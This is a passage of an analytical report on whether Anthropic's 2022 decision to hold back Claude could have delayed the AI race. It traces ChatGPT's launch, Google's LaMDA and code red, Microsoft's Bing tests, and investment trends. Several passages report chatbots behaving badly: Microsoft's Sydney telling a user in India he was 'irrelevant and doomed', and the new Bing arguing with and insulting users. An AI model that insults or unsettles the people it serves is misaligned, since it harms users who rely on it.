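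The most relevant testimony in the press came from Shivon Zilis, a former member of OpenAI's board. *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*, a Reuters court report carried in The Standard, quotes her as saying that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Neuralink, one of Musk's companies, and is the mother of four of his children. Her claim still fits what the other sources describe. OpenAI's chief executive gave his staff two weeks and told them not to think of the result as a product launch, so he may well not have consulted his board.

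Her account fits almost any motive, though. Altman could have left the board out because he was racing Anthropic, or because he considered a research preview too minor to raise with them. She didn't mention Anthropic in her testimony, as reported.

If Musk's lawyers knew of the rumour, they had some reason to bring it up, because a product rushed out to beat a competitor would have suited their argument that OpenAI had put commerce before its mission. But newspapers report only a small part of the testimony in a long trial, and exhibits that no reporter wrote about may contain more. Former executives have answered questions about Anthropic under oath. In a recent deposition mentioned by Reuters, one confirmed that OpenAI's board had "extremely briefly" considered merging the two companies after it fired Altman in 2023.

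Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time of the launch, said in recorded testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite". If so, the staff who believed they were racing Anthropic and the interviewers who heard about the zeitgeist may all be accurately reporting what he told them, but their accounts may be weak evidence of his motives. Murati has since founded a competing startup, but she also testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, which makes her criticism more credible.

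### What OpenAI knew about Claude

Reuters reports only that OpenAI "caught wind" of Anthropic's work on a chatbot. None of its four sources says that anyone at OpenAI had used Claude, watched a demonstration or read an internal document, and Reuters doesn't explain where the rumours came from. People who discuss AI safety online have speculated that somebody at OpenAI saw or heard about an impressive demo, but those who estimated the probability put it well below 50%.

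News of Claude could easily have leaked to OpenAI. Anthropic's founders had worked there less than two years earlier, and many employees of the two companies must have known one another. A rumour could also have come from Anthropic's partner trials. If these had begun by mid-November, people outside the company were already using Claude and could reasonably have concluded that it was close to release.

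NDTV quotes Amodei's remark that "a couple of other companies" also saw how powerful the models were in a passage about why Anthropic feared a race. In that context, the remark most naturally means that other companies understood what language models in general could do, probably from their own models. OpenAI certainly had one that could have shown it this. The remark therefore does not confirm that rivals had seen Claude.

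OpenAI already knew that a chatbot worked, so a leak could have taught it very little about technology. But it wasn't confident that anyone would want one, since its testers had been lukewarm and its staff weren't impressed. Altman may have taken the news that Anthropic was putting effort into a similar product as a sign that his own people were underrating theirs. If so, he was responding to information about the market as well as to a threat.

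There is therefore fairly good evidence that OpenAI had heard of Claude, but almost none that it had seen it. Holding the model back still limited who knew about it, since a rumour could alarm one company but a public launch would have shown Claude to every company and investor at once. Anthropic's caution can't by itself have caused OpenAI to release a chatbot to the public.

### Fear of a rival's model and fear of its launch

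Altman may have believed that Anthropic had a good chatbot or that it was about to launch one, and the difference matters for drawing lessons from the episode.

If Altman expected Anthropic to launch Claude within weeks, OpenAI released ChatGPT early to pre-empt it. A believable promise from Anthropic to keep Claude private until the spring would then have removed the reason to rush, and OpenAI might have gone back to preparing an assistant for GPT-4. If he was alarmed that Anthropic had the model at all, the promise would have mattered much less, because Anthropic could still have used Claude to attract researchers and investors, and could have built something stronger in private. Altman might even have seen the promise as a chance to claim the market while it had no competitors.

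The two-week deadline suggests that he expected a competitor to launch soon. A competitor's promising research project is a reason to speed up, but two weeks is an extreme deadline unless a launch is close. The Atlantic's phrase about beating a competitor to market also implies that the competitor was preparing to release a product. However, the rumour Reuters describes was only that Anthropic was "working on" a chatbot, with no mention of a release date, and some chief executives set very short deadlines out of habit. On balance, the evidence favours fear of a launch, with moderate confidence at best.

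If Altman did expect a release from Anthropic, he was probably wrong about the timing, since by Amodei's account Anthropic had decided to wait. But Anthropic had kept that decision to itself, so Altman had no way of knowing about it. Outsiders who hear that a startup has a working chatbot will naturally assume the company plans to sell it. That assumption was even more natural in mid-November, days after Anthropic's backer FTX went bankrupt, although Reuters doesn't connect the two events.

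Anthropic's secrecy thus undermined its restraint. By saying nothing, Anthropic avoided advertising what a chat assistant could do, but it also gave OpenAI no reason to believe that it was holding back. To reassure Altman, it would have had to admit, at least privately, that Claude existed, and then persuade him that it would keep its word after losing its main investor. Trust between the two companies was already low, because many people at OpenAI had seen the 2020 departure of Amodei and his colleagues as a rebuke to Altman. OpenAI would also have had no way to enforce the promise.

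## What Google and Microsoft had ready, and how they reacted

When ChatGPT launched, Google had kept its chatbots from the public for nearly three years, and Microsoft was testing one with Bing users in India. So the products they announced in February 2023 can't have been purely reactions to ChatGPT. Microsoft was already working towards a chat version of Bing and would probably have launched it in the first half of 2023 anyway. Google had refused several times to release its technology, and changed course under pressure from ChatGPT and then from Bing.

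### Google's chatbots, from Meena to LaMDA

Around 2018 Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project, then called Meena. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal investigation from March 2023, gives the fullest account of the project. Google trained Meena on 40 billion words of public social-media conversation and first described it in a 2020 research paper. The team wanted to release it, at least in a limited way, as OpenAI had first done with GPT-2. Google's leadership refused because the chatbot fell short of the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020.

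Noam Shazeer, who had helped to develop the Transformer, then joined De Freitas. They gave the program more data and computing power, and the team renamed it LaMDA, for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two prerecorded conversations with LaMDA at the company's annual conference, in which it answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. The public couldn't try it. De Freitas and Shazeer also hoped to build LaMDA into Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. The Assistant team ran experiments with it, but executives again didn't offer a public demo. Pichai asked the two researchers to stay but didn't promise to release LaMDA. They left in late 2021 and founded a chatbot startup, Character Technologies.

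Google gave safety, fairness and accuracy as its reasons. A spokesman told the Journal that a research prototype is a long way from a product people can safely use every day, and the company said it has to be more careful than a startup. It had some grounds for caution. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Adolf Hitler. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, said Google had fired her in a dispute over a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA, though Google denied firing her.

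Google also had a commercial reason to keep LaMDA private. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, as Grant and Metz pointed out in the New York Times in December 2022, and a person who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an advertisement. Until ChatGPT appeared, caution and commercial interest both favoured keeping LaMDA private, so Google's conduct up to then can't show which mattered more. Its later conduct is better evidence, because in early 2023 Google announced a public product based on LaMDA even though programs built on it still made up facts.

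Google may have come close to launching first. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who claimed that LaMDA was sentient, told the Journal that Google had considered releasing a version at its conference in May 2022 but dropped the idea after his claims caused controversy inside the company. Google fired Lemoine that year, and he has some reason to exaggerate his role. But Kelly reports in ITPro that Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, also claims that Google nearly launched before OpenAI. If they are right, Google was deciding against a release in the same spring that Anthropic trained the first Claude, and Anthropic's restraint could delay a race only while Google also held back.

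### GPT-4 and Bing before ChatGPT

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. "Finished" probably refers to pretraining, because OpenAI kept adjusting the model afterwards, partly with feedback from ChatGPT's users (OpenAI, *GPT-4*, 2023). OpenAI had also been planning the model's deployment since early August. ChatGPT therefore can't be the reason OpenAI built GPT-4, though it influenced how the model behaved at release.

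GPT-4 was the largest public advance in capability of that period, and OpenAI had finished training it before ChatGPT launched. The training run was nearly over when Amodei decided to hold Claude back in the summer of 2022. Launching Claude that June or July could hardly have made OpenAI train GPT-4 much faster, and withholding Claude can't have slowed the training. ChatGPT doesn't seem to have brought GPT-4's release forward either. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a date OpenAI officials had reportedly considered before ChatGPT launched.

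Jordi Ribas, who led Microsoft's search and AI work, wrote in *Building the New Bing* that OpenAI shared its next-generation model with Microsoft in the summer of 2022. He called it "game-changing" and much more powerful than the model behind ChatGPT, and said it inspired his team to explore how to bring it into Bing. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Meeting the AI moment* (2023) that a small group of the company's senior leaders and AI specialists had started using OpenAI's latest technology early in the summer of 2022. He wrote that progress they had expected around 2033 now seemed likely to arrive in 2023.

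Smith said "early" summer, which is before August, so his group may have used an unfinished GPT-4 or a different model. His comparison of it to ChatGPT doesn't settle which. Either way, Microsoft's leaders knew months before the public did that a language model could hold a useful conversation.

Neither post says when Microsoft decided to put the model into Bing, and exploring the idea is not the same as approving it. But Ribas wrote that his team had learned more from two weeks of public use than from "several months in the lab". The preview opened on 7 February 2023, so the lab work must have started by about the time ChatGPT launched, and probably earlier.

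The engineering also took time. GPT-4 on its own had no information about events after its training data ended, so Microsoft built a system called Prometheus around it. When a user asks a question, a component called the Bing Orchestrator works with the model to generate search queries, Bing's index returns current results, and the model uses them to write an answer with links to the sources. Ribas's colleagues also disagreed about whether chat should replace the page of results or appear on it, and designers went through several versions before they combined the two. A team working very quickly might do all this in ten weeks, but that would be surprising.

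Ribas and Smith both wrote in February 2023, when it suited Microsoft to look far-sighted. A complaint on the company's support forum is better evidence, because its author did not know that ChatGPT was about to launch. On 23 November 2022, a week before the launch, a user in India reported that a Bing chatbot named Sydney had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but found that they resembled what users of the new Bing encountered three months later. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing and said it had begun testing the chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Has Been Secretly Testing Its Bing Chatbot 'Sydney' For Years*, which summarises reporting by The Verge, the chat window in those tests closely resembled the one Microsoft later launched.

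Microsoft's statement didn't make clear which model the Indian users had been talking to in November. Madhyamam, an Indian news site summarising a New Yorker investigation, reports that Microsoft has since confirmed it tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, after first denying it. If the man who complained was using that version, ordinary people could chat with GPT-4 through Bing before they could chat with ChatGPT. The behaviour in his complaint is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

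By the same account, OpenAI advised against the Indian test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance from the safety board that the two companies had set up to review AI systems before release. If the test took place in the autumn of 2022, Microsoft skipped this review before ChatGPT could have put any pressure on it.

Some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would "steal the new Bing's thunder", according to a Wall Street Journal report from June 2023 that Lokmat Times relayed. Others thought Bing could learn from how the public used ChatGPT. Both views make sense only if Microsoft was already planning a new Bing. Although OpenAI had not moved slowly itself in November, it urged Microsoft to do so with GPT-4 and warned that Bing's inaccurate and strange replies might take time to reduce.

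Microsoft had little to lose by ignoring the advice. Kahn put Bing's share of the search market at about 3% and Google's at more than 90%. Microsoft already used OpenAI's models in GitHub Copilot, its tool for programmers, so adding chat to Bing continued an existing strategy.

### Microsoft's investment

Microsoft and OpenAI had been drawing closer for years before Microsoft's January 2023 investment of up to $10 billion, so the deal was not necessarily a response to ChatGPT. Microsoft had announced a $1 billion investment in 2019 and obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in 2020, a point its lawyer raised during Nadella's testimony, according to GeekWire. It had also invested $2 billion that neither company had disclosed before Fortune reported it in January 2023.

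Talks about the $10 billion began before the announcement. According to The Next Web, Elon Musk texted Altman about the investment in late 2022, and told a jury in 2026 that he lost trust in Altman when he learned of it. "Late 2022" could mean December, after ChatGPT came out, but according to Kahn, OpenAI was already raising money at the launch. So Microsoft would probably have invested without ChatGPT, though perhaps less, or on terms more favourable to Microsoft.

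The terms Kahn described already favoured Microsoft. It would receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made $92 billion. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes Microsoft planning documents from early 2023, which came out in court and include the same $92 billion target. Nadella testified that the investments had worked out well "because we took the risk". With so much money at stake, Microsoft had a strong incentive to put OpenAI's technology into products quickly.

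### The code red

When ChatGPT launched, it was less clear than it seems now how Google would react. On 5 December 2022, Carpenter argued in Fortune that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had little to gain from rushing out an early chatbot that earned no money and could damage trust in the company. But while ChatGPT was still new, Lemoine predicted in TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot* that if a real threat appeared, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA". He also overestimated LaMDA, saying it would easily beat ChatGPT.

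Grant and Metz first reported the code red later that month, using an internal memo and an audio recording they had obtained. They wrote that Pichai had "upended the work of numerous groups" to respond to the threat from ChatGPT. Google reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products. The reassignments were to last until a company conference expected in May 2023. One executive described the effort as make or break for Google's future.

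Li adds in *Google at 'code red' over ChatGPT as teams reassigned* that Google planned to offer LaMDA to other companies as a cloud service and might limit early prototypes to 500,000 users. Some prototypes might have lower trust and safety standards and carry a warning that they could produce false or offensive statements, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI's chatbot* (2022). Google was considering these lower standards less than a month after ChatGPT's launch, though in 2020 it had refused to release Meena because the system fell short of the company's safety standards.

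Pichai also called in Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had not been closely involved in running the company since 2019. They met executives several times in December and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*, which cites a January 2023 New York Times story. Kowatek's *Fearing ChatGPT, Google enlists founders Brin and Page in AI fight* reports that by January Google hoped to launch more than 20 new products in 2023 and show a version of its search engine with a chatbot.

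Briefly's *Google is now the best at AI* mentions that Pichai later denied declaring a code red. His denial may be narrowly true, since Grant and Metz attributed the declaration to Google's management. It hardly affects the argument, because the memo and the reassigned teams matter more than the label.

Google's code red is the clearest case in the episode of one company changing course because of another's release. The documents date from within a month of ChatGPT's launch and give ChatGPT as the reason. They describe Google moving staff from one job to another, which meant giving up some of their earlier work.

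But much of what those people worked on already existed. Google had LaMDA, and Elizabeth Reid, its vice president of search, told the Journal that the company had run internal demonstrations of search products that used generative AI since early 2022. Before the code red, Google had also described several image generators and planned to offer them through AI Test Kitchen, its app for trying experimental models. Some of the 20 products must therefore have been existing projects that were given a new deadline.

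Pichai has suggested that ChatGPT made only a modest difference to when Google launched its chatbot. In a 2025 interview quoted in *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025), he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". Bard opened to the public 111 days after ChatGPT's launch, which is also a few months. Read literally, Pichai's estimate implies that ChatGPT hardly brought Google's launch forward.

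That is hard to believe, because in the same interview he said Google's chatbot still had too many problems in late 2022 for people to accept it from Google. A company also doesn't usually disrupt its departments to meet a date it would have met anyway. In November 2022 a Google research vice president, Zoubin Ghahramani, was still joking about the excitement over OpenAI's image generator. "We're not in this to get the 'likes' and the clicks," he said, in an Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat (2023). Pichai also has a reason to say Google lost narrowly. His remark is fair evidence that Google had some intention of launching a chatbot eventually, but weak evidence of when.

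### February 2023

The code red had a deadline in May, but Google announced Bard on 6 February. Google already knew about ChatGPT when it chose May, so ChatGPT alone can't explain why it moved three months early, but Microsoft's plans can. In January the press reported that Microsoft planned to put ChatGPT into Bing, and Google announced Bard the day before Microsoft's event. On 8 February Google showed Bard again in Paris, at an event it said it had originally scheduled to discuss more regional search features. Google told the Journal that, because there was so much excitement, it wanted to get Bard to testers "even if it wasn't perfect". This is the closest Google came to admitting that competition had changed its standard for a release.

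The haste soon showed in a promotional clip, where Bard's answer wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, which another telescope had taken in 2004. Alphabet's shares fell by about 8% on 8 February, erasing roughly $100 billion in market value. Microsoft's demonstration also contained factual errors, so investors were probably worried more about Google losing its lead in search than about the mistake itself. The fall increased the pressure on Google to release more. On 21 March it began giving the public limited access to Bard, according to *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*. By then, Google had withheld its chatbots for about three years counting from the Meena paper, or 22 months counting from Pichai's demonstration of LaMDA.

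On the day of the Bing launch, Nadella told The Verge that he hoped Google would respond and that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". Neuron Makers, a history of the field, explains that this was a shrewd provocation because a chatbot's answer costs much more to produce than a page of links and takes up space that Google could sell to advertisers. Microsoft had hardly any search advertising to lose, so a move to chat would hurt Google far more. Microsoft had the same incentive before ChatGPT launched.

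The new Bing soon behaved as badly as Sydney had in India, arguing with users and insulting some of them. Mollman (2023) recounts that a two-hour conversation left Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, "deeply unsettled" and "even frightened". Microsoft found that very long sessions could confuse the model, so it limited the length of chats.

Microsoft had 76 days between the Indian complaint and the launch, so a rush to answer ChatGPT doesn't explain these failures well. The complaint was on Microsoft's own website, and more time would have helped only if someone there had read it. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* reports that a Microsoft executive first said Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", and later conceded that his team had apparently missed some cases.

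At Google, more people objected. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that the company's head of AI governance had overruled a risk evaluation in which members of her own team judged Bard unready. An earlier Bloomberg report, relayed by Search Engine Land, quoted another employee describing an "unhealthy combination of abnormally high expectations and great insecurity" around AI projects. These accounts come from unhappy staff, and Google disputed that it was in a panic, but they agree with what the New York Times had learned in December about lower standards for prototypes. ChatGPT and Bing together probably weakened safety review at Google, whereas Microsoft's review seems to have been weak already.

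The same month, Google merged its two AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, under DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis. Google had let the two compete for staff and computing power since it bought DeepMind in 2014. It could have merged them for efficiency at any time, so a merger less than five months after ChatGPT's launch was probably a response to it. The merger may have affected the capability race more than anything else Google did in those months, because it put the company's best researchers to work on the same large models.

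### Chatbots that set off nothing

Releasing a chatbot to the public was not enough by itself to start the scramble, since Meta, the owner of Facebook, had done so months before ChatGPT. On 5 August 2022 it put BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. The chatbot had 175 billion parameters, as many as GPT-3, and could search the internet. Reporters got it to criticise Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and then most people forgot about it. On 15 November Meta released Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers and other reference material that could write summaries and encyclopaedia-style articles. Scientists quickly showed that it produced confident nonsense, and Meta withdrew the public demo after three days. ChatGPT had the same flaw when it launched two weeks later.

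Character Technologies also opened its service in 2022, letting users talk to imitations of famous people such as Socrates. Few people knew more about chatbots than its founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, and Google knew who they were, yet it did not declare a code red over their product. Sydney had been chatting with some Bing users since late 2020 without alarming anyone.

ChatGPT was more useful than all of these. Kahn wrote that it could hold long conversations and write almost anything a person asked for, including business plans and computer code, in about a second. On the first day, a software executive had it correct his code and a food blogger had it write a recipe. BlenderBot could chat but was poor at tasks. Galactica was built for scientific writing, not conversation, and Character's bots were mainly for entertainment. BlenderBot was as large as GPT-3, so its size can't explain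 why it was less useful. OpenAI's tuning with human feedback is the better explanation.

ChatGPT was also easy to access. Anyone in the countries OpenAI served could open a free account and post its answers online, and so many people opened accounts that OpenAI had to halt new sign-ups within days. Sydney may have run on a better model, but Microsoft offered it only in some markets, inside a search engine that few people used.

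The Claude of 2022 was probably useful enough, since Anthropic had also tuned it with human feedback. It is less certain that it would have been easy to reach. If Anthropic had offered it only on request, as it did in March 2023, the launch might have drawn as little attention as Character's did. A free website would have been much more dangerous from Amodei's point of view, so his fear was reasonable if he was considering a free public launch, but exaggerated if he was considering a release to a few business partners.

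The four quiet releases can't show whether a very useful chatbot with few users would have been enough to prompt a reaction, because the sample is small and each release differed from ChatGPT in several ways. But Google's staff had judged LaMDA's quality for years, and it took ChatGPT's popularity to change what their executives did. This suggests that popularity mattered more than the technology, at least for Google.

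### The scramble without ChatGPT

The records support more confidence about some parts of what would have happened than about others if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Anthropic had continued to withhold Claude.

| Event | Main evidence that it was coming anyway | Likely course without ChatGPT | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release | OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 | Spring 2023 | High |
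| A chat version of Bing | Microsoft saw the new model in summer 2022 and had a chat mode running in India by November | First half of 2023 | Fairly high |
| Microsoft's large investment | OpenAI was already raising money | Early 2023, perhaps on other terms | Moderate |
| A public chatbot from Google | Search demonstrations since early 2022, and Pichai's later estimate | A few months after Bing's launch | Moderate |
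| The code red and the merger of Google's laboratories | None | Later, if a rival's product alarmed Google | Low |

The least certain part of this account is when Microsoft would have launched the new Bing if ChatGPT hadn't already captured the public's attention. Microsoft might have waited for GPT-4's public release or followed OpenAI's advice to go slowly. But some of its employees regretted that ChatGPT had come first, which suggests they had expected Bing to make the first impression. Bing would probably have launched between February and June 2023. Minutes of the meeting at which Microsoft approved the product would narrow this down, but none have become public.

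Bing would then have alarmed Google by itself, because Microsoft was attacking Google's search business and could afford to keep doing so. Google might have responded more slowly, because ChatGPT would not have prepared the public for the new Bing, and because Bing's insults to its users would have been a good reason to wait. Regulators might also have first seen the technology in its most alarming form.

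By this estimate, ChatGPT brought the product race forward by roughly two to seven months, so restraint that winter could have delayed the race by no more than that. Even if Anthropic's example had persuaded OpenAI to wait, Microsoft had its own plans and could have used GPT-4 to carry them out.

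## Investment, computing power and release dates before and after ChatGPT

The product race clearly sped up after ChatGPT's launch at the end of 2022, with public chat assistants multiplying within months. The evidence on investment is mixed. Venture capital moved towards generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in 2023, but capital spending by the largest technology companies rose sharply only in 2024. The capability race did not speed up at the time of the launch. Developers increased the computing power used for their largest models at about the same rate before and after it, and the best models' test scores began to rise faster only in 2024.

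### How to look for a break

To make a before-and-after comparison, an analyst fits a trend to figures from well before an event, extends it past the event and measures how far the later figures depart from it. The extended trend represents what would have happened without the event, in this case a 2023 without ChatGPT. The departure may be a one-off jump, after which growth continues at its old rate, or a lasting change in the growth rate.

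Comparing figures from before and after ChatGPT's launch mixes its effects with those of other changes around the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve raised US interest rates from near zero to more than 4% that year, which made investors warier of young companies. FTX collapsed in November. Image generators had been drawing attention to generative AI since the summer. GPT-4 came out 104 days after ChatGPT, so yearly figures can't separate the effects of the two.

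A comparison group can help separate the effect of ChatGPT's launch from the effects of other changes, such as higher interest rates. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), a study of new firms, compares areas where somebody had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with areas where nobody had, before and after the last quarter of 2022. Higher interest rates affect both kinds of area, so a gap between them that opens only after the launch is more likely to be due to the launch. Parts of the AI industry can also serve as rough comparison groups for one another.

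Slow effects are harder to detect. A company can change a launch date in weeks, but it needs a year or more to build a data centre and train a model there. By the time the model appears, many other things have changed too.

### Chat assistants before and after

In the year before ChatGPT, Meta's BlenderBot 3 was the only general chat assistant that a large developer announced and opened to the public. In the year that began with ChatGPT, eight companies launched one.

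| Date | Developer and product | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2022 | Meta, BlenderBot 3 | Adults in the United States |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI, ChatGPT | The public |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft, new Bing | A limited preview group |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic, Claude | Customers whom Anthropic approved |
| 16 March 2023 | Baidu, Ernie Bot | Invited users, then the Chinese public from 31 August |
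| 21 March 2023 | Google, Bard | Part of the public |
| April 2023 | Alibaba, Tongyi Qianwen | Invited testers, then the Chinese public from September |
| 11 July 2023 | Anthropic, Claude 2 | The public |
| September 2023 | Meta, Meta AI | Users of its apps in the United States |
| November 2023 | xAI, Grok | Some subscribers to X |

Four companies launched chatbots within sixteen weeks of ChatGPT's release. Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, had been building language models under the name Ernie since 2019, so like Google it already had much of the technology. The dates of the Chinese public launches are weaker evidence of competition, because Chinese companies had to wait for government approval.

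Records of who could use which model count against the possibility that these companies all became ready at about the same time and ChatGPT was merely the first to appear. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains how Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. A table in its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives the score, date and access status of models going back to December 2021.

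Seven models from the year before ChatGPT score above 100 in that table. Developers kept five of them private: Google's PaLM and GLaM, DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, and a joint model from Microsoft and Nvidia. OpenAI built the other two and sold access to them. The table has 18 dated models above 100 from the year after the launch, built by eight developers. All were released except a mid-sized version of Meta's Llama 2. Five of the 18 are Chinese, compared with none of the earlier seven.

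Google's PaLM, from April 2022, scores 114.6, compared with 118.6 for GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model family behind ChatGPT. The uncertainty ranges overlap. Google therefore had a comparable model almost eight months before ChatGPT, so a lack of technology can't explain why it launched a chatbot later than OpenAI.

The count exaggerates the change somewhat. The table includes only models with published test results, so it omits the 2022 version of Claude and any other model that a company kept secret. Several entries are different sizes of the same model. A third of the 18 are Meta's Llama models or a version that another company adapted from them, and Meta had been giving away language models since at least May 2022. Even so, the change from two usable models out of seven to 17 out of 18 is too large to come from these flaws alone.

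### Private investment

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts private investment in AI companies worldwide, mostly venture capital and private equity. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives the yearly capital spending of the hyperscalers, the technology companies that run the largest data centres.

| Year | Private investment in AI companies ($bn) | Hyperscalers' capital spending ($bn) | Change in capital spending |
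|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 145.4 | 131 | +35% |
| 2022 | 113.0 | 159 | +21% |
| 2023 | 104.3 | 154 | −3% |
| 2024 | 151.5 | 241 | +56% |
| 2025 | 344.7 | 416 | +73% |
| 2026 | not yet available | 777 (analysts' forecast) | +87% |

Private investment in AI fell in the year after ChatGPT's launch and did not pass its 2021 level until 2024, so the total alone does not show a boom starting in November 2022.

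Private investment in generative AI, by contrast, reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure, according to the 2024 edition of Stanford's report. The 2025 edition gave $33.9 billion for 2024. The 2026 edition gives $170.9 billion for 2025, an increase it puts at more than 200%. The increase from $33.9 billion would be about 400%, so Stanford has probably revised the earlier years upwards. The figures from different editions therefore don't form a consistent series, but no plausible revision would remove the jump in 2023.

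The rest of the AI sector can serve as the comparison group. Subtracting generative AI from total investment leaves roughly $110 billion in 2022 and $79 billion in 2023, a fall of more than a quarter. Both groups faced the same interest rates, so rates can't explain why investment in generative AI grew eightfold while investment in the rest shrank. But the groups weren't independent, because an investor who put money into a chatbot company had less left for a robotics company. In its first year, the boom seems mainly to have redirected money that would have gone into AI anyway.

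Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2026) warns that single large deals can cause spikes in this series. Microsoft's commitment of up to $10 billion to OpenAI could account for much of the 2023 figure if Stanford's data provider counted it in full, and OpenAI was already raising money when ChatGPT came out. The provider identifies generative AI companies by keywords and industry tags. Startups had an incentive to describe themselves that way after ChatGPT, so some of the growth may be relabelling.

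### Capital spending

Venture capital is the smaller part of the investment race, since the hyperscalers pay for data centres mostly out of their own funds. Their spending grew by about 28% a year from 2020, when it was $97 billion, to 2022, then fell slightly in 2023. Had the earlier growth continued, spending would have reached about $261 billion in 2024 and $333 billion in 2025. It was actually $241 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025, so it did not rise above its old trend until 2025.

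That calculation is crude because it rests on three yearly figures from the pandemic, when Amazon was also expanding its delivery business. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* notes that Amazon's total still includes warehouses and trucks. If Amazon cut back on those in 2023, its spending on AI may have risen even though the total stayed flat. Companies can order chips much faster than they can put up buildings, and Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

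Several analysts nevertheless date the boom to ChatGPT. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* reports that quarterly capital spending grew by almost 180% over three years, to $142 billion in the third quarter of 2025. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch, when "AI fever took hold". Comparing a quarter in 2022 with one in 2025 doesn't show when the growth began, and in the yearly figures nearly all of it came after 2023.

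Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* calculates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together increased their capital spending by about 70% a year. Its trend begins with GPT-4's release in the spring of 2023, so it doesn't allow a comparison with the period before ChatGPT. In a related analysis, Epoch AI found that the companies' cash from operations grew by only about 23% a year over the same period, so having more cash to spend probably doesn't fully explain the increase. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Companies that invest nearly everything they earn are either betting heavily on future demand or afraid of falling behind, and the spending totals can't show which.

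*Big Tech hyperscalers will spend $700 billion on AI infrastructure this year* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would spend about $520 billion over the full year, so spending would have to rise steeply in the remaining quarters to reach the forecast of $777 billion.

### Share prices

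Share prices react within days, so they isolate the effect of a single event better than yearly totals do. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) studied companies listed in the United States. According to LeCompte's summary in *Impact of AI on Stock Valuations*, the study used ChatGPT to score tasks and estimate how much of the work in each occupation generative AI could do. It then calculated each company's exposure from the mix of occupations in its workforce.

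One study tracked an "Artificial Minus Human" portfolio, which buys shares in the companies most exposed to generative AI and bets against the least exposed, so movements of the whole market largely cancel out. The portfolio earned 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. A later version of the study, *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024), gives 0.44% a day, or about 4.5% over ten trading days. *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market*, in UCLA Anderson Review, reports that portfolios based on the same measure gained 9% in the first four months, so about half of the gain came in the first two weeks.

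This is a large effect. Investors could have read about GPT-3 in 2020 and PaLM in April 2022, yet ChatGPT, a free website, changed their view of which companies would benefit. Amodei's fear that a public demonstration would attract money therefore looks reasonable.

However, the study doesn't measure the investment race directly. *Generative AI and Firm Values*, the slides for a talk by Eisfeldt, Taska and colleagues (2025), distinguishes companies that use AI to become more productive, which are the study's focus, from companies that sell it. A bank whose clerks can work faster becomes more valuable without funding any AI development. The study also can't rule out the effect of other news from early December 2022 that favoured office-based companies over the rest, although the speed of the reaction makes ChatGPT the most likely cause.

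Later AI releases also moved share prices. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines 29 releases by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek from 2024 onwards. It finds that shares that had more closely followed a measure of AI use over the previous 13 weeks did better in the days around a release. If investors react to releases in general, they would probably have reacted to a different first chatbot too, provided enough of them had noticed it.

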